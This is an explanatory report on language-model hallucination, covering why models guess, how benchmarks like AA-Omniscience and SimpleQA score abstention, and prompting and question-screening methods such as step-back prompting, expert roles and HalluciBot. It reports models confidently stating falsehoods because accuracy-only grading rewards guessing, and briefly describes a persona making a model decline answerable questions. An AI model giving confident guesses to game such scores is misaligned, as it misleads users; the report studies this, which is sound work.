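# Prompting and question screening to reduce hallucination in language models

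## Why language models state falsehoods and how factual answers are scored

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and people use them to look things up. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to catch because they have the same assured tone and specific detail as correct answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

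Some remedies work on the finished answer, for instance by checking it against a search engine, while others act before the model writes anything. A developer or user can change the prompt or the question so that the model answers correctly or declines. A system can also screen questions by estimating how likely each one is to draw a false answer, then decline the risky ones, search for the answer or ask the user what they meant. How well these methods can work depends on how a model produces answers, and any claim that they work depends on how people score those answers.

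### How a model writes an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", the most likely continuation is a date, even if the correct date never appeared in the model's training text.

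The prompt is the text that the model starts from. In a chatbot, it usually consists of the user's message and a system prompt, which the developer writes and places before the conversation. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as to keep answers short or to admit uncertainty.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and facts from that text become stored knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Post-training then shapes the model to follow instructions and give helpful replies. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, concludes that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

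Hallucinations come in two kinds. In the first, a model contradicts text in its prompt, as when it summarises a contract and gets the deadline wrong. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. In the second kind, a model misstates a fact about the world, as with the birthday. That was a closed-book question, one that the model must answer from stored knowledge alone, so nothing in the prompt could have exposed the error.

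### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace the errors to pretraining and their persistence to the way people grade models.

Their account of pretraining turns on rare facts. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that sees enough text stops misspelling. Birthdays follow none: a person's name does not predict the date, and a false date looks exactly as plausible as the true one. To turn this into mathematics, they compare writing with the simpler task of sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half drawn at random from the plausible errors. Any language model can sort the pile, if one counts as "valid" every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They then prove that

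error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ plausible errors) − δ

For birthdays the fraction in brackets is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. So when the model sorts true birthdays from false ones no better than chance for some people, the sorting error is near one half, and nearly every date it writes for them is wrong.

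They estimate how common such facts are using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be one the sample did not contain. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

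This lower bound on the error rate leaves some errors unexplained. For example, models have been notorious for inventing references, even though the titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, on CVs and publishers' pages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less well than a database does. The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable, because a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to output "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate.

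Post-training could in principle teach a chatbot to abstain, which means declining to answer with a reply such as "I don't know". Kalai and his co-authors argue that grading works against this. Developers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks, most of which report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Abstentions and wrong answers both score zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, so a model that guesses has a higher expected accuracy than an otherwise identical model that abstains. Of ten influential benchmarks that the team examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might well have graded it below an answer containing factual errors. Developers select models partly on such scores, which favours models that guess when they don't know the answer.

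The incentive to guess is real, but it is less certain how much of today's guessing it explains. The team offers a proof about expected scores, a survey of benchmarks and some informative comparisons between finished models. They did not train one model under two grading schemes and compare the results.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper. It uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

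| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place o4-mini, the older model, slightly above GPT-5-mini, though o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. When the test was rerun in the 2026 study, the pattern was the same but the accuracy gap was wider (20.6% for o4-mini, 16.0% for GPT-5-mini). When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% against 20.2% for o4-mini. The older model had led because it guessed more often, and there is no sign that it had more facts stored.

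### Coverage, calibration and AUROC

When a model can decline to answer, accuracy alone does not describe its performance. Coverage, the share of questions it answers, also matters. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of questions and o4-mini answered 99%. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right (22 of every 48) and o4-mini got 24% right (24 of every 99). Low coverage can make a poor model look good, since a model that answers only one easy question in a hundred can get 100% of its answers right and still be almost useless.

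Abstaining more often sometimes appears not to reduce the number of correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how well models describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained more. Since these are different models, the comparison does not show how many more correct answers Llama would have given by guessing. Three other models on the same test, including GPT-5-Mini, declined to answer about half of the questions or more.

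Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A model that states 70% confidence in each of a hundred answers should get about 70 of them right. If it gets only 40 right, it is overconfident. Good calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated. Stated confidence helps only if it is used, for instance to withhold low-confidence answers.

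AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to methods that give each question or answer a score, such as an estimated risk of error. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a screening method scores five questions for risk. The two that drew false answers scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that drew correct answers scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each question in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The question that drew a false answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

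AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five would leave it at 0.83 but change the calibration. Even with a high AUROC, someone still has to decide what score is too risky, and that decision determines the coverage.

### AA-Omniscience and the current scores

The most up-to-date public comparison of how often models answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question that asks for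 the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. The test has three main measures:

- Accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a guess raises the score on average only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the replies that were not correct. Many papers use the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives lower numbers. The 26% and 75% in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison become 33% and 99% under the AA-Omniscience definition.

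The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67), but it is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Those are Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4% each, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

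Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and net score. It answers 79 of every 100 questions correctly. Its net score of 67 is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so about 12 answers are wrong. Those 12 are about 57% of the 21 replies that are not correct, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 51% to 63%. So when the most accurate model on the test fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, despite an instruction to answer only if confident.

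The measures disagree because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly. With both rates as fractions, the net score is 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)). Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is high but applies to relatively few questions. A hypothetical model with 20% accuracy and an 8% hallucination rate would give about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, half as many as Fable 5.2, but its net score would be 14 because it would answer only 20 correctly. OpenAI uses Māori to illustrate why small models can do well on the hallucination rate. A model with no Māori can decline every question in the language, whereas one with a little has to estimate which of its answers are likely to be right.

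Results from the original version show the same disagreement among real models. The counts of wrong answers below, and some of the other figures, were calculated from the published figures using the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |
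| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 | 43 |

Among the three models from 2025, GPT-5 has the best accuracy, Haiku the lowest hallucination rate and Opus the best net score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 they tested. For the models in the last two rows, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had the same net score as Fable 5, because its extra right and wrong answers cancelled out. The net score gives errors and correct answers equal weight, so Fable 5 is the better choice for anyone, such as a pharmacist, for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

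### The main views on prevention

Researchers who try to prevent false answers before a model gives them disagree about what to change:

- A well-chosen prompt can help a model recall facts that it has stored but would otherwise get wrong.
- The wording of a question already carries signs of risk, and rewriting a risky question makes a false answer less likely.
- A model makes fewer errors when its prompt requires it to cite a text or to check its own draft.
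- A model guesses less when its prompt states what a wrong answer costs and allows it to decline.
- A model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes internally as it reads, can warn of an error before it writes a word.
- Some questions rest on an untrue assumption or leave out something essential, and a system should catch those before it looks for an answer.
- Training largely settles when a model guesses, and prompts cannot do much that training has not already done.

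## The case for prompts that help a model recall what it knows

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one stored. The wording of a prompt changes the probability of every possible answer, so a different prompt might make the stored answer the most likely one. This approach is attractive because it replaces wrong answers with right ones, so coverage does not have to fall.

Researchers who test such prompts usually report only accuracy. A model can also raise its accuracy by guessing more often, so a gain is only indirect evidence of fewer hallucinations.

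### Changing the wording

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Given the prompt "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the correct answer, second. Given "DirectX is created by ___", it ranked Microsoft first. A model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the question, so a failed prompt does not prove that the fact is missing. The results from any single prompt therefore give only a lower bound on what the model has stored.

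To raise that bound, they used a benchmark with 41 relations, such as place of death or record label. Each relation had up to 1,000 facts and one handwritten prompt. They produced alternative prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both halves of a known fact and kept the connecting words, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". They also translated prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. Then they used a separate set of facts to learn how much weight each prompt deserved, and combined the results:

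score of answer y = w₁ × log P₁(y) + w₂ × log P₂(y) + …

Here P₁(y) is the probability of y under the first prompt and w₁ is that prompt's weight. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so an answer scores badly if any heavily weighted prompt makes it very unlikely.

With the handwritten prompts, the smaller version of BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. The best single prompt for each relation raised this to 34.1%, and the weighted combination raised it to 39.6%. The larger version went from 32.3% to 43.9%. Changing just one word, from "in" to "at", in "x plays in y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. For 52.6% of the facts, at least one prompt in the collection led the smaller model to the right answer, though nobody could have picked that prompt without already knowing the answer.

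Some of the gain may come from better guessing. The benchmark's answers are lopsided (more than half of the native languages are French), and always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22%. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, the combination raised accuracy from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half of the headline gain. The method also needs known facts of the same type to choose the prompts, so it suits extracting thousands of birthplaces from a model but not answering a single question.

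### Asking a more general question first

Step-back prompting works on one question at a time. The prompt includes at least one example of turning a narrow question into a broader one. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates the method with the question of which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. The model first generates a broader question about Leopold's education history, gathers the relevant facts, and then uses them to answer the original question. For a physics problem about a heated gas, the model first names the principle involved, the ideal gas law.

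They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. The table gives accuracy on high-school science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects.

| Model | Subject | Plain question | Step by step | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | Physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L | Chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
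| Llama2-70B | Physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama2-70B | Chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 85.6% |

For GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, step-back prompting added almost nothing to ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its 1.6-point lead on the physics test amounts to two or three of the 151 questions. With PaLM-2L, the method introduced more than one new physics error for every two it corrected.

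The largest gain came on TimeQA, a set of questions about who did what and when. PaLM-2L scored 41.5% on the plain questions and 68.7% with step-back prompting. But that version also searched for relevant passages, so the gain is weak evidence of better recall. Searching with the original question alone gave 57.4%, which suggests that much of the broader question's benefit came from improving the search. The paper also lists a score of 66% for step-back prompting without the ordinary search results, but it describes the broader question as a search query on this test, so that score may also have depended on retrieved passages. The method's inventors do not expect it to help with very simple questions, such as who was president of the United States in 2000.

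Later researchers have used the technique largely for search. *Say Less, Mean More* (2025) turns a claim about Alex Sink's salary and job cuts as a bank president into a broader question about what Sink did in that post, and the system starts its search for evidence with this question. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) includes step-back prompting among several options for writing search queries. Researchers also compare newer methods with step-back prompting, as in *RAISE* (2025), a paper on scientific reasoning.

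### Why reasoning can help with a single fact

Reasoning models often recall related facts before they answer, without any special prompt. It is less obvious why writing out the steps should help with an isolated fact, such as a birthday, than why it helps with arithmetic.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps a model recall what it knows. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off, so they could compare the two modes while keeping the model's stored knowledge the same. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds simple questions from templates. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact.

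For each question they sampled up to 100 answers and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a question with 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2% but pass@50 is about 75%. Such a fact is within the model's reach, but a user who asks once will almost never see it.

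Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. Its advantage often grew with the number of samples, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the advantage should have shrunk, because the model without reasoning would eventually have found the same answers. The growing advantage fits an earlier finding by Gekhman and others that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in many attempts. The relative gains were larger for weaker models, so the strongest models probably have less to gain.

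The benefit does not seem to come from breaking questions into parts. It was no larger on the questions that SimpleQA-Verified labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

The team then tested two other explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is that reasoning helps just because it gives the model more computation. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so every token it processes before the answer adds more. To separate this effect from the content of the reasoning, they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

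Writing the phrase only once helped less than long filler, so the filler's length mattered as well as having reasoning switched on. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model wrongly answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct year, 2018, with long filler, but was wrong again with the single phrase. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

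In another of the paper's experiments, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets. If those figures are comparable, filler accounts for most of the benefit for a user who sees only one answer. But over many samples, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

The other explanation is that writing down related facts makes the right answer more probable. The researchers had a language model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and remove any statement that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then added the remaining facts to the prompt and switched reasoning off. The facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning and did considerably better than meaningless text of similar length.

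One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. When the researchers deleted the tenth king from the list and gave the model the rest, it still answered correctly. Given meaningless text instead of the list, it named the seventh king. The researchers' filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so an answer could remain on a list in some other role, which may have made the lists look somewhat more helpful than they were.

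Because the model supplies these facts itself, some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check them. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that gap could arise because obscure questions lead to both false facts and false answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and a smaller gap remained. They plotted accuracy on attempts with false facts against accuracy on attempts with only true ones, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Some of the points rest on as few as ten attempts in each group, and noise from such small samples can flatten a fitted line on its own, so the slopes are weaker evidence than they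 appear. The researchers also did not insert false facts to test their effect, so the evidence that false facts cause false answers is indirect.

In a simulation, keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The simulation used web search to check the facts, but a system with web search could often look up the answer directly.

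### Asking the model to think step by step

If reasoning improves recall, asking for more of it might help further. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. They tested the models closed-book on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (real Google searches), and used MATH (competition problems) for comparison. Each cell gives the score without and then with the added words.

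| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% → 61.2% | 30.7% → 32.0% | 80.9% → 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% → 56.1% | 28.0% → 28.7% | 85.8% → 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% → 91.5% | 57.0% → 58.1% | 90.4% → 91.6% |

The instruction raised scores in all eight factual comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, though only the TriviaQA gain was statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt conclude that training has taught these models to reason well about mathematics by default but not about facts. GPT-5.2 does not fit this explanation, because it gained as much on MATH as on the factual questions.

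Reasoning made a much larger difference than asking the model to reason. When Ma and Hewitt switched off reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, its TriviaQA score fell by 14.9 points.

The instruction "Let's think step by step" has lost much of its early effect, possibly because many models now reason without being told to. A well-known 2022 study reported that it improved accuracy by an average of about 36%. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested it on six models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, and found an average improvement of zero on 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand. Without the instruction, GPT-4o already wrote replies of about 530 characters.

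Such comparisons depend on whether the "direct" answer includes reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its direct answer. They therefore obtained direct answers in two ways, either by asking for the answer alone or by writing the beginning of the answer themselves and cutting the model off a few words later. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting improved the commercial model Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points over the first method and by 16.0 points over the second.

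So published figures can understate what reasoning contributes, but they may still be a fair guide to what a user gains by asking for it. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off. The benefit was also small on HotpotQA, the one test in their study that centres on facts. Its questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the median gain from step-by-step prompting was 0.7 points.

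To get a larger improvement, Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer earned 1 point if it exactly matched the reference and 0.5 if it only contained it, with a small deduction for bad formatting. The model's TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions, which was not part of the training, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. Its SimpleQA score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

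The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, and it did not look better to a human reader. Often the model just wrote the correct answer sooner. The reward for abstaining was also no higher than the reward for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and his co-authors criticise in benchmarks.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, got larger gains by training models to answer without written reasoning. They removed test questions that asked for the same facts as the training questions, so the models could not just memorise the answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 21.4% to 34.1%. The untrained models usually produced the newly correct answers at least once in 256 attempts, so training had mostly turned rare correct answers into the most likely ones. Step-by-step prompting gave the same models smaller and less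 consistent gains, and taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped. No method produced a meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the models had very rarely been right before training. These results support the view that models store facts they fail to recall, but they also suggest that training improves recall more than prompting does.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can absorb false statements they produce during training, which may be a drawback of training a model on its own reasoning. To test for this on TriviaQA, the researchers took statements from the models' reasoning, used web search to find false ones, and turned those into multiple-choice questions.

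### Telling the model that it is an expert

Another popular technique is to give the model a role, such as "You are a world-class expert in physics". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested roles of this kind in their developer guides, but in tests such roles have mostly failed to improve accuracy. The idea is plausible, since experts' writing contains fewer mistakes and a prompt that resembles the start of an expert's answer might make a correct continuation more likely.

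Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions with open models from four families. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy over using no role, and some reduced it. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight improved accuracy significantly, but their attempts to predict that role often did no better than picking one at random. Jiang's collection of prompts has the same problem, which is worse on multiple-choice questions because 162 attempts will often include the right option by luck. Vaugrante and colleagues also tested expert roles and found an average improvement of 1%, which was not significant.

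Newer models gave much the same result. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, and asked each question 25 times with every prompt. No expert role reliably improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the subject. The only significant gain on that benchmark came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. This raised its accuracy by 9.8 points, which the researchers regard as a quirk of that model.

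On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert role. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly with five of the roles, including by 8.9 points with the engineering role. The standard system prompt used as the baseline already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what a more specific role adds to general praise.

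A mismatched role could also make a model abstain. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of every 25 attempts, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. These refusals reduce coverage for a reason unrelated to what the model has stored.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that giving a model an expert role could reduce its accuracy. In their main comparison, MMLU accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. Roles did improve scores for writing and for extracting information, and a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes the model towards following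 instructions about style and format, and that this interferes with recall.

Their results for individual models make that explanation uncertain. An expert role matched to the subject lowered MMLU accuracy in all five models for which they give full results, but the drop ranged from 1.4 points for Mistral-7B to 22.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. On social science questions, Llama fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so poor recall alone can hardly explain the fall. The role may have changed the form of the model's replies in a way the scoring did not handle. All five models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is unknown.

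MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA are also imperfect tests of recall. Many of their questions require calculation or several steps of reasoning, and all of them list the correct answer among the options, so the model has to recognise it rather than produce it. These studies are good evidence against expert roles as a general way to improve accuracy, but weaker evidence about their effect on closed-book questions with a single short answer.

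SimpleQA is closer to that case, and *Who's Asking?* (2025) used it in a related experiment, with prompts that described the person asking the question rather than the model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet answered 12.2% of the questions correctly with no description, 12.9% when the description fitted the topic and 5.1% when it did not. Irrelevant descriptions reduced correct answers far more than relevant ones increased them, though the drop could reflect more abstentions as well as more wrong answers.

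## The case for judging and rewriting a question from its text

Developers write the prompts but not the users' questions, some of which are badly worded. "Tell me about Tesla" could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. A person might ask which one the user meant, but a model can pick one without asking. The argument for rewriting questions is that vague or tangled wording makes a false answer more likely, and that a system can detect this risk from the text and reword the question before the model answers it. Unlike predictors that use hidden states, the system needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with closed models such as GPT-4o. It also repairs risky questions instead of refusing them.

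Researchers at J.P. Morgan have measured which features of a question are associated with errors, trained a small model to predict the risk, and built a system that chooses a rewrite for each question.

### Which features go with errors

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied 369,837 English questions from 13 datasets. About 202,000 were closed-book questions from sets such as TriviaQA, 86,000 came with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and 82,000 were multiple-choice.

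A model may have memorised a well-known test question along with its answer, so the researchers had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question rather than rely on the original wording. A language model then judged the answers. A question counted as safe if all six answers were right, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong. Of the questions with a passage, 8% were risky, compared with 23% of the multiple-choice questions and 45% of the closed-book ones.

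GPT-4o also labelled each question for 17 features, such as negation and anaphora (a word like "he" or "it" that refers back to something). The researchers then fitted an ordinal regression, which estimates how each feature moves a question along an ordered scale, in this case from safe to risky:

log(odds of a category above k) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τₖ

Here x₁ is 1 if the question has the first feature and 0 otherwise, β₁ is that feature's weight, and τₖ is the boundary between category k and the next one up. A feature's odds ratio is e^β. For lack of specificity, β is 0.868, so the odds ratio is 2.38. If a specific question had a 25% chance of being risky, an otherwise identical vague one would have a 44% chance.

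The last column of the table gives the change in a question's chance of being risky, as a range across two estimation methods. These estimates come from a second analysis, which compared questions that were similar in their other features, format and dataset.

| Feature | Example | Odds ratio | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | "Tell me about Tesla." | 2.38 | +20 to +21 points |
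| Clause complexity | "Although sales fell, margins improved." | 1.76 | +8 to +10 points |
| Negation | "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?" | 1.36 | No estimate |
| Anaphora | "Is he the same person who founded the company?" | 1.24 | +6 to +7 points |
| Rare words | "Define syzygy in orbital mechanics." | 1.10 | +1 to +2 points |
| Superlatives | "What is the fastest marine mammal?" | 0.90 | −3 points |
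| Clear intention | "Extract the chemical formula from the passage." | 0.85 | No estimate |
| Answerability | "Who wrote The Road?" | 0.33 | No estimate |

Several features that trouble human readers, such as rare words and superlatives, made little difference. Negation had the third-highest odds ratio, but its effect is doubtful because it appears only after the regression controls for other features. Its simple correlation with risk is only 0.03. Presupposition, where a question takes something for granted, had an odds ratio of 1.06, which is unsurprising because 87% of the questions presupposed something and most such assumptions are true.

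Among closed-book questions, risk rose with length, which fits the result for clause complexity. Longer questions were safer overall, but the measure of length appears to include the passage, and questions with a passage were the safest group.

### Why the link may not be causal

Watson and colleagues describe these results as associations. They did not test whether making vague questions specific improved the answers, and people may phrase obscure questions differently from easy ones. None of the 17 features directly measures how well known the answer is, although Kalai and his co-authors trace many errors to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong answer to "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?", even though the question is short, specific and clear.

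Answerability has the strongest link with low risk, but it may partly measure how well known the answer is. GPT-4o was instructed to mark a question as answerable if the supplied text or widely known facts would settle it, and a model's judgement of what is widely known probably depends on what it has stored. About 93% of the questions were marked answerable, which left too few comparable unanswerable questions for an adjusted estimate. Rewriting an unanswerable question to make it answerable also turns it into a different question.

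Vagueness can also raise the measured error rate without causing any false statements. If a question has two reasonable readings and the answer key covers only one, a true answer to the other counts as an error. The adjusted figure of about 20 points is the study's best evidence that wording matters, but it probably includes some of these cases.

The labels are also noisy. The instructions used "What is the weather like in Java?" as an example of an ambiguous question because Java could be a programming language, but the word "weather" makes it clear that the question is about the island.

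The researchers use these results to suggest adding a time, place or name to the question, stating the task explicitly, and clarifying any word that has two meanings. They did not test whether these edits work in the study.

### Predicting the risk with HalluciBot

Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, had already used the same number of questions from the same datasets to train HalluciBot, a small model that predicts whether a question will draw a false answer. They built it in four steps:

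1. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question in five "radically different" ways.
2. Six separate instances of GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered one version, either the original or a rewrite. This produced 2.2 million answers.
3. Software compared the answers with the key. If even one of the six was wrong, the question received the label "hallucinatory".
4. RoBERTa, an encoder (a model that reads and classifies text but does not write it), learned to predict the label from the original question and a tag for its format.

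The expensive part happens once, during training. After that, HalluciBot screens a question without calling a large language model at all.

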